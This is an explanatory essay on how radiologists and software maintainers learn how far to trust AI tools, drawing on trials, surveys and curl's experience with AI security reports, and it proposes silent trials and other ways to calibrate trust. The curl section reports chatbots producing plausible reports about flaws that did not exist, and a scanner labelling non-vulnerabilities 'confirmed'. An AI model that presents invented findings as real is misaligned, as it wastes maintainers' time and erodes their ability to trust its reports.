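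Newer software has done better in a randomised trial. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers assigned 105,934 women to two screening groups between April 2021 and December 2022. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, AI software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The software also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

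Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, meaning cancers that doctors diagnose after a clear screening but before the next one is due, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
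|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that AI-supported screening reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%. The trial also established that interval cancers were not more than 20% higher with AI support, the limit the researchers had set in advance. It did not establish the headline claim of a 12% cut in interval cancers, because the margin of error runs from 35% fewer to 18% more.

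The gain in sensitivity is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is hard to interpret. The published rates imply that radiologists found about 338 cancers at screening in the AI group and 262 in the other group, and that about 82 interval cancers later appeared in the AI group and 93 in the other. If all 76 extra cancers would otherwise have caused symptoms before the next screening, the AI group should have had about 76 fewer interval cancers, not 11. Most of the extra cancers would probably have surfaced later than that, or never. Finding cancers early may save lives, but finding cancers that would never have surfaced is overdiagnosis, and both raise sensitivity.

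Still, unlike with the older software, false recalls did not rise. The trial cannot show how much of this result came from better software and how much from using it in a new way, to decide which mammograms needed a second reader. It also does not show how individual radiologists' trust changed.

### Five years with a lung clot detector

A pulmonary embolism is a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. It kills more than 30% of untreated patients and fewer than 10% of treated patients. To find one, a radiologist looks through hundreds of CT images for dark gaps in blood vessels that injected dye should have turned white.

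*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studies a large hospital system that introduced an AI tool for detecting blood clots at eight sites between August 2019 and July 2022. When the tool detected a clot, it moved the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue and showed an orange alert, with a heat map over the suspicious area. For the typical radiologist, 99.7% of alerts arrived after she had opened the scan, so the tool served mainly as a second opinion.

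The study covers 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists from 2012 to 2024, including the years before the AI tool arrived. The period after it arrived includes 187 radiologists and 53,880 scans with a recorded AI result. The table shows how those scans divide.

| | Radiologist diagnosed a clot | Radiologist found none |
|---|---|---|
| AI flagged a clot | 8.9% | 1.7% |
| AI found none | 1.6% | 87.8% |

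On average, radiologists accepted 84% of the tool's flags and agreed with 97% of its clear results. The two kinds of disagreement were almost equally common, at 1.7% and 1.6% of scans. The acceptance percentages differ mostly because the tool flagged only about one scan in nine, so a similar number of disagreements is a much larger share of the flags. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues conclude instead that radiologists accept clear results more readily.

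Radiologists rejected nearly 30% of the tool's flags in the first year. By the second year they rejected 12–13%, and the rate then roughly levelled off. When the tool found no clot, radiologists diagnosed one anyway in 2–3% of cases throughout.

Most of the radiologists had few results of their own to learn from. The median radiologist read 5.4 of these scans a month and would see about seven flags a year, while one of the busiest, with 30 scans a month, would see almost 40. Either the busy radiologists account for most of the change, or radiologists also learned from their colleagues.

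Radiologists still differed widely in the fifth year. Those who disagreed most with the tool rejected about half of its flags, while the median radiologist rejected almost none. Some of this spread must be due to chance. If every radiologist saw seven flags a year and had the same 13% chance of rejecting each one, 38% of them would reject none in a year and 5% would reject at least three. The real differences between radiologists are therefore probably smaller than the differences in the yearly figures.

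Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues looked for traits that might explain the differences. Women rejected 11.6% of flags and men 18.0%, while years of experience made no clear difference. Radiologists who moved the cursor over the AI's image for about a quarter of alerts accepted 91% of flags, compared with 81% for those who did so for 8% or 45% of alerts. The 8% group may have been ignoring the tool, and the 45% group may have been checking it critically. Each of these differences would be fairly unlikely to arise by chance on its own, but the team made many comparisons, so a few such results are to be expected by chance.

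Diagnosis was not noticeably slower with the tool. The average time from ordering a scan to diagnosis went from 3.6 to 3.7 hours, even as the average number of scans per radiologist rose from 5.3 to 10.4 a month. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues describe patients' death rates as roughly unchanged. That is true of deaths within a year, but deaths within 30 days rose from 4.3% to 5.1% of patients, a difference about five times its standard error. It is hard to attribute either this rise or any benefit to the tool, because the AI period included the COVID-19 pandemic and the share of scans from emergency departments rose from 56% to 75%.

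### Learning or automation bias

Radiologists may have rejected fewer flags because they learned that the tool was usually right, or because they stopped checking it carefully. The rejection rate alone is not enough to distinguish the two explanations, because it does not show which flags were false. The next table gives two invented histories for 100 flags a year, both of which match the observed fall from 30% to 12%.

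| | If 12 of 100 flags are false | If 30 of 100 flags are false |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected in year one | 12 false flags and 18 real clots | 30 false flags |
| Rejected in year two | 12 false flags | 12 false flags |
| Mistakes in year one | 18 missed clots | None |
| Mistakes in year two | None | 18 false flags accepted |

In the first history, radiologists trust the tool too little at first, then learn to trust it as much as its reliability warrants, and 18 more patients get the treatment they need. In the second, their trust starts at the right level but grows too high, and 18 patients take blood thinners for clots they do not have. Hospital policy could also have contributed, for example if radiologists feared blame for overruling a correct flag.

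The flags themselves may also have changed. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues say that the tool's core function stayed the same while its interface improved, but the mix of patients shifted and new sites joined. If the tool had flagged about 11% of scans every year, the fall in rejections should have raised the share of scans with a diagnosed clot by almost two percentage points, but the study found no discernible change. The monthly figures varied between 7% and 14%, which could hide such a rise, but the tool may also have raised fewer false flags in later years.

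Follow-up scans give only limited evidence of who was right in disagreements with the AI. Of 35,896 patients whose first scan had an AI result, 1,375 had another scan within 30 days. The percentages for the two kinds of disagreement are consistent with groups of only about 48 and 26 patients.

| First scan | Second scan: both found a clot | Second scan: neither did | Second scan: only the radiologist did |
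|---|---|---|---|
| Only the radiologist found a clot | 15% | 54% | 31% |
| Only the AI found a clot | 31% | 65% | 4% |

A clot can dissolve within a month, especially with treatment, so a clear second scan is weak evidence that the first diagnosis was wrong. Even when the radiologist and the tool had both found a clot on the first scan, they both found one again on only 36% of second scans. The 54% is therefore not a reliable measure of how often the radiologists were wrong when they overruled a clear result.

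The 31% in the bottom row is more worrying, because it represents about eight patients whose flags a radiologist had rejected and who later had a clot that a radiologist and the tool both detected. Some of those flags were probably correct, though a new clot could have formed in the meantime. Doctors order second scans for patients who are still unwell, so these eight cases cannot show how often rejected flags were right in general. The follow-up scans also don't show whether radiologists' judgement improved between the first year and the second.

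To find out, researchers would need an independent answer for each scan. A panel of specialists could read a random sample of flagged scans from every year, both accepted and rejected, without seeing the tool's result or the original report. If the radiologists had learned, they should have rejected fewer real clots in later years but just as many of the false flags. If automation bias had grown, they should have accepted more of the false flags. Recording each radiologist's opinion before the alert appeared would also show how often a flag changed her mind.

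Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues hope to estimate how the tool affected radiologists' skill and patients' health. Their plan relies on the fact that sites got the tool at different times and patients reached radiologists more or less at random.

### What radiologists say about a brain-bleed detector

Radiologists who use a tool every day may still have a low opinion of it. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian report a 2026 survey of 65 radiologists who read scans remotely for a US network. All had access to an FDA-cleared tool that marks possible bleeding in the brain on CT scans.

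| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| False positives are infrequent enough to be acceptable | 18.5% |
| The tool correctly identifies most bleeds | 32.3% |
| I trust it when it agrees with me | 50.8% |
| I trust it when it conflicts with my first impression | 3.1% |
| Time spent on false positives outweighs the benefits | 33.8% |
| I look less carefully when it finds nothing | 6.2% |
| I would recommend continuing to use it | 29.2% |

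A tool can prevent a mistake only if it disagrees with the person about to make it, and just two of the 65 respondents trusted the tool when it disagreed with them. Their doubts may be justified. If a specialist has found no bleed and the tool often mistakes harmless calcium deposits for blood, its flag is probably wrong. But Del Gaizo and colleagues measured trust, not the tool's reliability, so their survey cannot show whether the two match.

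The survey answers do not necessarily conflict with the lung clot study, where radiologists accepted most flags. Many of those flags probably agreed with what the radiologist had already seen. People can also distrust a tool in general and still follow it in particular cases. In addition, people with complaints may have been keener to respond to the survey. Few respondents said they looked less carefully, but this is weak evidence against automation bias because people may not notice when they do.

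The false positives did more than waste time. About 31% of the radiologists said frequent false alerts made them second-guess their own decisions, and 32% felt legally vulnerable when they overruled the tool. Among specialists in brain imaging, 12 of 23 thought the time spent on false positives outweighed the benefits, compared with 10 of the 42 others, perhaps because the specialists needed the tool's help less. Several respondents wrote that the tool mostly found obvious bleeds, and some wrote that its results arrived too late to be useful.

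### AI-written security reports at curl

In software, the reliability of AI findings has changed much faster. The free program curl transfers data over the internet and has an estimated 30 billion installations, including in phones, cars and televisions. Anyone can report a suspected security flaw to the small team that maintains curl, and the team decides whether it is a vulnerability, an ordinary bug or not a problem. Each report is in effect a flag, and the share of reports the team confirms is their positive predictive value.

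Before AI-written reports became common, that share was about 15%. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, reported in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that it had dropped to about 5% for the year by early July 2025. About a fifth of the reports were "AI slop", meaning plausible-looking text about flaws that did not exist. One reporter claimed a "novel exploit leveraging stream dependency cycles in the HTTP/3 protocol stack", according to LWN, a news site about free software. When the team asked such reporters questions, the replies were often apologies written by a chatbot.

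The project had been paying rewards for confirmed vulnerabilities, which gave people a reason to send in whatever a chatbot produced. It ended the rewards at the start of February 2026 and moved its reporting system from the HackerOne website to GitHub, then back in March. By April, reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, almost all of them involved AI, and the confirmed share was back to 15–16% (Stenberg, 2026, *High-Quality Chaos*).

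Ending the rewards probably helped, but it cannot explain everything. In the 12 February issue of his email newsletter, *Daniel's week*, Stenberg noted that the number of reports had fallen but some AI slop was still arriving. The good reports came weeks later. Developers on other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they were seeing the same trend, and a change in curl's rules could not have caused that. Better AI models and people who had learned to use them are the more likely cause.

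The share of reports that were real vulnerabilities returned to 15%, but the team had far more reports to handle than before. In mid-2025 they received about two a week, so at 5% they would find one real vulnerability every ten weeks. By May 2026 they were getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to *curl up 2026 summary* (Stenberg, 2026). At 15%, that means about one real vulnerability a week, along with six reports that are not. The reports had become far more useful but also more exhausting. The maintainers refused all vulnerability reports for all of July so that they could rest, and Stenberg (2026) called this possibly the project's best decision in a long while.

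Even strong AI models remained unreliable at judging how serious a flaw was. In May, a scan of curl with Anthropic's Mythos model listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg recounts that the curl team agreed with only one. Three were false positives about behaviour that curl's documentation already described, and the other was an ordinary bug. In September, a researcher at Anthropic used the company's new scanner to find one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in years. In rare conditions, the flaw could have let a malicious server run its own code on a user's computer. The team confirmed it within hours and brought forward the next release, which fixed it and 21 other vulnerabilities on 14 October.

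In November the same scanning service reported 45 vulnerabilities at once. The team's verdicts appear in Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

| The team's verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Real vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Real bug, but not a vulnerability | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong, with a fix that would have created the flaw it described | 1 |

The scanner identified a real problem in 41 of 45 cases (91%), but a real vulnerability in only 11%. This 11% is not directly comparable with April's 15–16% because the team had since raised its standard for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, so some reports it would have confirmed in the spring now count as ordinary bugs.

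By late 2026, made-up reports had almost disappeared, and the team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities during the year. But the maintainers were still struggling with the volume of reports. Since 26 October they have asked people to report all but the most serious flaws in public, so that more volunteers can help assess them. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit the minor ones.

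### How these cases compare with MRI

The curl team learned within a few months how reliable an AI tool's findings were, while doctors took decades to learn the same about back scans, largely because the curl team could check a finding more quickly and easily.

| | MRI of the back | Lung clot detector | Security reports at curl |
|---|---|---|---|
| How users check a finding | Surgery can confirm the damage but not that it causes the pain | Look at the scan again | Read the code or run a program that triggers the flaw |
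| When they learn the answer | Often never | At once if the clot is obvious, otherwise perhaps never | Usually within hours or days |
| What changed as they learned | Scanners became sharper | The interface and the mix of patients | The AI models, the people using them and the team's own standard |

A good report to curl now includes a short program that triggers the flaw, so two maintainers who disagree about whether the flaw exists can run the program and see. A radiologist can look again at a suspected clot, but if it is small and faint, she may remain just as unsure, and the patient's recovery will not prove her right. A maintainer can therefore learn from nearly every report, a radiologist from some of her flags, and a doctor treating back pain from very few.

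Even with quick checks, the curl team still had to decide which real findings mattered. The 36 ordinary bugs in November resemble the bulging discs in people without back pain. They were real, but most had never caused anyone trouble. Stenberg notes that AI tools tend to find faults no user has ever run into, often by combining options in ways that nobody would in practice. The team also had to learn that a program people have used for decades contains many harmless faults, and it responded by raising the threshold at which it calls a fault a vulnerability.

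The team lowers the base rate of real flaws by fixing the ones it finds, whereas a doctor sees harmless disc abnormalities about as often in each new group of patients. Earlier AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 fixes before the Mythos scan, and Stenberg observed that new flaws were slowly becoming harder to find. As the vulnerabilities run out, a larger share of an equally good tool's reports will be wrong or trivial. New code adds flaws, so the base rate may never reach zero, but last year's share of confirmed reports is a poor guide to next year's.

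### When an update makes trust wrong

A tool's reliability can also change when its maker updates it. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) showed in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* that an update that makes an AI system more accurate can make its user less accurate, because the user has learned when to trust the old version and the new one makes mistakes in different cases.

Suppose the nodule tool judges 100 suspicious spots, of which 20 are near the ribs, 20 near the heart and 60 elsewhere. The radiologist has learned that the old version is poor near the ribs, so she ignores it there and gets 18 of 20 right on her own. She follows the tool everywhere else.

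| Correct judgements | Near ribs (20) | Near heart (20) | Elsewhere (60) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version alone | 8 | 19 | 57 | 84 |
| Radiologist with old version | 18 | 19 | 57 | 94 |
| New version alone | 19 | 12 | 59 | 90 |
| Radiologist with new version, old habits | 18 | 12 | 59 | 89 |
| Radiologist with new version, after relearning | 19 | 18 | 59 | 96 |

The update raises the tool's own score from 84 to 90 but lowers the radiologist's from 94 to 89. Out of habit, she now trusts the tool too much near the heart, where it has become worse, and too little near the ribs, where it has improved. Once she learns the new pattern, she does better than ever, but until then she makes five more mistakes per 100 spots than before the update. Later updates could each cause another such period. An announcement that the new version is "more accurate" would be true but might encourage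 her to trust the tool more near the heart, where she should trust it less.

Bansal and colleagues proposed training a new version with an extra penalty for errors that the old one did not make. In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) found the same problem in language models. When developers replace the underlying model with a newer one, a system built on it gets some answers wrong that it used to get right. Their training method reduced these new errors by up to 40%.

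At curl, the danger was mostly trusting AI-written reports too little. A maintainer who concluded in 2025 that they were junk would have been nearly right. If she had kept ignoring them, she would have missed the serious flaw that Anthropic's scanner found in September 2026. Many people still urge the project to "ignore the slop", but Stenberg answers that this would leave real vulnerabilities unfixed.

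Long experience can make this kind of mistake harder to correct. Suppose a maintainer starts out undecided and sees 100 reports, of which 5 are right. If the true share of correct reports then rises to 15% and she gives every report equal weight, she will need more than 800 further reports to bring her estimate within one percentage point of the new share. At one report a day, that would take over two years. She would adapt faster if she gave recent reports more weight or started a new tally whenever the tools clearly changed, but she may not know that a tool has changed.

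Results from slow studies may not apply to the current version of a tool. Interval cancers can take two years to appear, so the MASAI results published in January 2026 describe software that radiologists used in 2021 and 2022. A hospital that buys the product today may get a newer version, which could be better overall but still miss some cancers that the tested version would have caught.

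## Ways to make the learning period shorter or cheaper

Published trials often describe an older version of a tool, used on other hospitals' patients, so a hospital needs to find out for itself how reliable its copy is. It can run the tool silently, on real cases but with the results hidden from everyone treating those patients. This prevents staff from acting on wrong flags or giving up on the tool after a bad first week.

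### Running the tool silently first

Researchers in Toronto built an AI model to predict from ultrasound images which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery. On images held back from its training data, the model caught 92% of the kidneys that needed surgery and cleared 69% of the rest. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a test of the model from August to December 2020, without using its predictions in patients' care. The model flagged all 523 scans, but only 26% showed a kidney that needed surgery, so its flags could not help doctors tell which infants needed it.

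The model did worse on the new images mainly because many were PNG files, while the training images were JPEG files. The team had first suspected a change in the patients, who were younger than before and more often had trouble with the right kidney, but adjusting for age and side made almost no difference. Converting the new images to JPEG restored most of the model's ability to tell which kidneys needed surgery. The team then retrained the model and ran it silently on 711 more scans, where it caught 97% of the kidneys that needed surgery and cleared 54% of the rest. At those rates, about one flag in five was correct.

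The silent run also gave less biased evidence than live use would have. A flag counted as correct if the child went on to have surgery. If surgeons had seen the flags, they might have operated because of them, and each of those operations would have made the model look more accurate.

How long a silent trial has to last depends on how precise an answer the hospital needs. To estimate the share of correct flags, p, to within a margin d with 95% confidence, it must check about this many flags:

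n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

If 60% of flags are correct and the margin is 5 percentage points, n is 3.84 × 0.24 / 0.0025, or about 370 flags. A user who sees one flag a week would need seven years to collect that many, and her tool would probably have changed by then. Fifty such users pooling their results would need less than eight weeks. In the lung clot study, the median radiologist saw about seven flags a year and would need more than 50 years, but together the radiologists received about 5,700 flags.

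Pooling users' results works only if their cases are alike. An average reliability of 60% could come from 80% at one hospital and 40% at another, and it would be wrong for both.

Checking flags also doesn't show how many nodules the tool missed. A tool whose flags are correct 60% of the time could be catching 90% of nodules or only 30%, so the hospital must check a sample of unflagged scans too. That sample may have to be large. The nodule tool left 8,920 of 10,000 scans unflagged, and 10 of those contained a nodule. If the hospital checked 370 of the unflagged scans at random, it would have a 66% chance of finding no missed nodules. If it found none, it could be confident only that fewer than about 0.8% of unflagged scans contained one, which would allow for about 72 missed nodules, compared with the 90 that the tool caught.

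In a silent trial, the radiologist's ordinary reports help check for missed nodules without extra scan reading, because comparing them with the tool's results shows which nodules she found and the tool did not. This comparison cannot reveal nodules that both missed. Checking more of the scans that the tool scored just below its threshold would find misses faster, but the hospital would need to allow for the uneven sampling when it estimates the total number of misses.

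Silent trials are practical in a busy hospital. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes how a team ran a model silently on 1,052 admissions over six months. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, another team hid the results of chest X-ray software from radiologists and used those results to choose the software's settings. But hospitals have little guidance on how to run silent trials well. A review described in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) found that methods and measures varied hugely.

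The main weakness of a silent trial is that its hidden results can't affect anyone, so it can't show whether radiologists will follow wrong flags or ignore correct ones. It also can't show whether patients benefit. *AI as an intervention* points out that showing this takes a more expensive randomised trial.

### Telling users how often the tool is wrong

Once a hospital has measured the tool's error rate, it can tell the radiologists. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) tested this approach in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*. They asked 70 people at a Canadian university to search sonar images for naval mines, which appeared in half the images. An automated aid marked suspected mines and was right on 83% of images. The researchers switched the aid between two settings with different false alarm rates. They told one group about the change and left the other to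 work it out.

| | Fewer false alarms | More false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 50 images without a mine | 6 (12%) | 12 (24%) |
| Mines missed out of 50 | 11 | 5 |
| Share of flags correct | 87% | 79% |
| Share of flags correct if 1% of images had mines | 6% | 4% |

The informed group trusted the aid more at both settings. The uninformed group reported mines more readily when the aid was set to report them more readily, while the informed group reported them about as readily at either setting. But knowing the rate did not make people significantly better at finding mines. Participants were right on 81–82% of images with the aid and on 84% in a later round without it. More trust is an improvement only if trust was too low before, and the experiment does not show that it was.

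The wording of the message may have been part of the problem. Participants heard that the aid would raise a false alarm on 12% or 24% of trials, but those were shares of the images without mines, which came to 6% and 12% of all images. Even a correctly worded rate could mislead. If only 1% of images had mines, 96% of flags would be wrong at the 24% setting, as the last row of the table shows. Knocton and colleagues suggest that researchers test a message that gives the positive predictive value instead.

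Describing a tool's weaknesses in words and examples has not worked much better. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 British adults an AI system's assessments of 15 skin lesions. Some participants first saw a confident and an unconfident example of its output, and a demonstration that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photo could change the result a great deal. Others saw no examples first. The first group trusted the assessments slightly more, at 73 points out of 100 compared with 67. Whether their trust was better calibrated depended on which measure of the system's performance the researchers compared it with.

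Trust did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases either, which is unsurprising because participants never learned whether a lesion was cancerous. Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction. The set of cases explained about 31% of the variation in the gap between people's trust and the system's performance, and the introduction added only 3%. But much of that 31% may come from how the gap is calculated. If everyone gave a trust rating of 70, the gap would still be larger for people given cases on which the system performed poorly than for people given cases on which it performed well. The set of cases explained only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves.

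Warning people about errors can also make them more willing to keep a tool. Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019), in *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, built an email assistant that highlighted meeting requests. In early tests people expected it to be right about 75% of the time, so the researchers made it right only 50% of the time to disappoint them. Over 20 emails, one version made eight false highlights and missed two requests, while the other made two false highlights and missed eight requests. Before starting, some participants saw a dial showing the 50% accuracy, some saw examples of how the assistant decided, and some got a slider for making it more or less sensitive.

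These introductions raised acceptance of the version that missed more requests from 4.56 to 5.23 on a seven-point scale. They made no difference for the version with many false highlights, which people already liked fairly well. A false highlight is easy to ignore, whereas a missed request means scheduling the meeting by hand. The slider had the clearest effect, even though the researchers had already chosen each participant's version. The introductions didn't make people more accurate at the task or significantly faster.

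Greater acceptance of a tool that is wrong half the time is not obviously good, but it could help if it stops people from abandoning a useful tool too soon, as two-thirds of the undecided users in the Beta model eventually did. The remedy also takes little time, since participants spent an average of only 15 seconds looking at the introductions.

### Printing the baseline beside the finding

A radiologist's report can include how common a finding is in healthy people. A doctor who reads that a patient has a bulging disc would then also see that many people of that age have one without any pain. Small studies had suggested that patients got less treatment when their reports included such figures. *The Effect of Including Benchmark Prevalence Data of Common Imaging Findings* (Jarvik, Meier and colleagues, 2020) describes a much larger test of the idea, a trial called LIRE.

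The trial covered 238,886 patients who had a lower-back scan or X-ray ordered by a primary care clinician at clinics in four American health systems from 2013 to 2016. The researchers randomly assigned each clinic one of five dates, six months apart, to start adding the figures to reports. They could therefore compare each clinic with itself before the change and with clinics that had not yet started.

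| In the year after the scan | Usual report | Report with baseline figures |
|---|---|---|
| Spine care received (median, in billing units) | 3.56 | 3.53 |
| Opioid prescription from a clinician in the trial | 37.0% | 36.2% |
| Opioid prescription from any clinician | 47.5% | 47.1% |

The figures did not reduce the amount of care. The difference was 0.7%, with a margin of error from a 2.9% reduction to a 1.5% increase, so the trial rules out any large average effect. The drop in opioid prescriptions was barely statistically significant, at one fewer patient with a prescription in every 125. When Jarvik and colleagues also counted prescriptions from clinicians outside the trial, the drop shrank by half and could easily be due to chance. Opioid prescribing was also falling across the country, and although the researchers adjusted for this, they could not be sure they had fully removed its effect.

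The disappointing result has several possible explanations. About 80% of the patients had X-rays, which are less likely than MRI to lead to injections or surgery. Among the 19% who had MRI, care fell by 3.4%, but that could also be due to chance. The figures arrived after the doctor had ordered the scan, and they didn't address payment, patients' expectations or fear of missing a disease. Many of the doctors may already have known that abnormal discs are common, since Boden's study was more than 20 years old. The trial therefore shows that a printed reminder changes little in a settled practice, but not what effect the same figures would have had in the 1980s, when doctors had no other way to learn them.

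The figures at least seem to have done no harm, since deaths and emergency visits did not rise. Adding a standard paragraph to a report costs very little once the research exists. For a new AI tool, a silent trial could supply the figures.

### Showing users outcomes and failures

A hospital can send each radiologist the biopsy or follow-up results for the AI tool's flags that she acted on and for a sample of those she dismissed. Radiologists rarely learn these results otherwise.

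People can see the outcomes and still misjudge a tool's accuracy. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, had 107 people review 90 images in which software had tried to find human faces. Its errors were easy to see. The software was right on 80% of images throughout, but people thought it was less accurate in the last round than in the first. Participants who had to correct each error by redrawing the boxes around faces were more likely to think the software had got worse. According to the paper's summary, making corrections also lowered trust, but the difference was not significant in this experiment. When the task was to sort textbook passages by subject, people thought the software was improving, although its accuracy was again constant.

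The researchers asked participants to estimate accuracy without counting. A hospital has no reason to impose that rule, since software can keep and display a separate count for each kind of mark.

Training can show users an AI tool's failures before those failures occur at work. *When Should Someone Trust an AI Teammate's Predictions?* (Zewe, 2022) describes a method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Trainees answered questions about written passages and could hand any question to an AI system without seeing its answer first. After each practice question, they saw the correct answer and two similar cases that helped explain why the AI had been right or wrong. Finally, they wrote down a rule, such as that the AI was bad at questions about flowers.

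About half of the trainees wrote accurate rules. They then got 63% of questions right, compared with 54% for the other trainees and 57% for untrained people who could see the AI's answers. The gap between the two groups of trainees probably overstates the lesson's effect, because people who can work out an accurate rule may also be better at answering questions. Overall, the trainees did about as well as the untrained group, even though the trainees had to decide whether to rely on answers they could not see. Even trainees with accurate rules did not always follow them.

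Software could also try to correct users' trust while they work. In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) tested such a system with 15 people who used a chatbot for hiring, financial or legal tasks. The system estimated each person's trust from their ratings and from whether they accepted the chatbot's answers. It displayed a warning if this differed too much from an estimate of how trustworthy the chatbot was. A hidden observer sometimes inserted flaws into the chatbot's answers or had the chatbot correct them.

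The warnings alone did little to change people's trust. When the system judged that someone trusted the chatbot too much and only displayed a warning, the person's estimated trust stayed the same in 21 of 26 cases. It also stayed the same in 16 of the 25 cases where the chatbot's answers got worse. When the chatbot also explained or corrected itself, estimated trust usually changed, but it rose more often than it fell. With so few people and no comparison group, these counts can't show what caused the changes.

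In the test, the system took its first estimate of the chatbot's trustworthiness, 0.925 out of 1, from the underlying model's score on a general knowledge exam, so it classed every participant as trusting the chatbot too little before they had asked any questions. Software can move trust towards the right level only if someone has measured how reliable the tool is on the task at hand, and that reliability is unknown when the tool is new.

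### Widening the tool's role in stages

A hospital can increase its reliance on a tool in stages. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* treats silent evaluation, in which the tool's results are hidden, as one stage before live use, and live use can be divided into stages too. At first, the radiologist might record her own opinion before seeing the tool's result. Later the tool could sort her queue, and eventually it might select which scans need only one reader, as in the MASAI trial.

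A hospital needs different evidence for each new role it gives the tool. To act on flags, radiologists need to know how many are correct, which takes a few hundred checked flags. To skip a second reading of unflagged scans, they need to know how many of those scans contain a missed nodule. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 checked scans with no misses. Hospitals should therefore usually let a tool raise flags before they let it clear scans. If an update changes the tool's errors, the hospital may have to go back a stage.

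This approach is sensible, but there is little direct evidence for it. According to *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of how hospitals deploy clinical AI, few studies show how organisations monitor, adapt or retire their models. Hospitals could produce better evidence by copying the design of the LIRE trial. Departments would adopt a new stage on different dates, in random order, so that researchers could compare those that have adopted it with those still waiting. All the departments would eventually get the tool.

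### When waiting costs more than it saves

If a tool is already better than current practice, patients miss out on the benefit for as long as its results are hidden from doctors. *Transforming sepsis management* raises this problem with silent trials of software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, because they may withhold warnings that doctors could have acted on.

Suppose a good tool would prevent one serious error a week, a bad one would cause one a week, and staff would take 26 weeks to notice a bad tool without a silent trial. During an eight-week silent trial, the hospital would miss the chance to prevent eight errors if the tool is good, but it would avoid 26 errors if the tool is bad. If q is the chance that the tool is bad, the trial is worthwhile when 26 × q is greater than 8 × (1 − q), or when q is above 24%. A hospital might reasonably put the chance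 lower than that for a tool that had done well at several similar hospitals, in which case it should start using the tool and check the results as it goes. If the silent trial took seven years because one user had to collect 370 flags alone, it would be worthwhile only if the tool were at least 93% likely to be bad.

The extra cancers found in the MASAI trial showed that it can be hard to tell whether a tool is better. A hospital can also reduce the harm from waiting by having a separate radiologist check the hidden flags each day and call back any patient who needs treatment. Her checks would count towards the 370 too.

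A very short silent run is nearly always worth the delay. By the same calculation, one week is worthwhile if the chance of a bad tool is above 4%. A week is too short to measure an error rate precisely, but it can reveal a badly broken tool. The Toronto team's model processed about 24 scans a week and flagged every one, when it should have flagged about half based on its earlier results.
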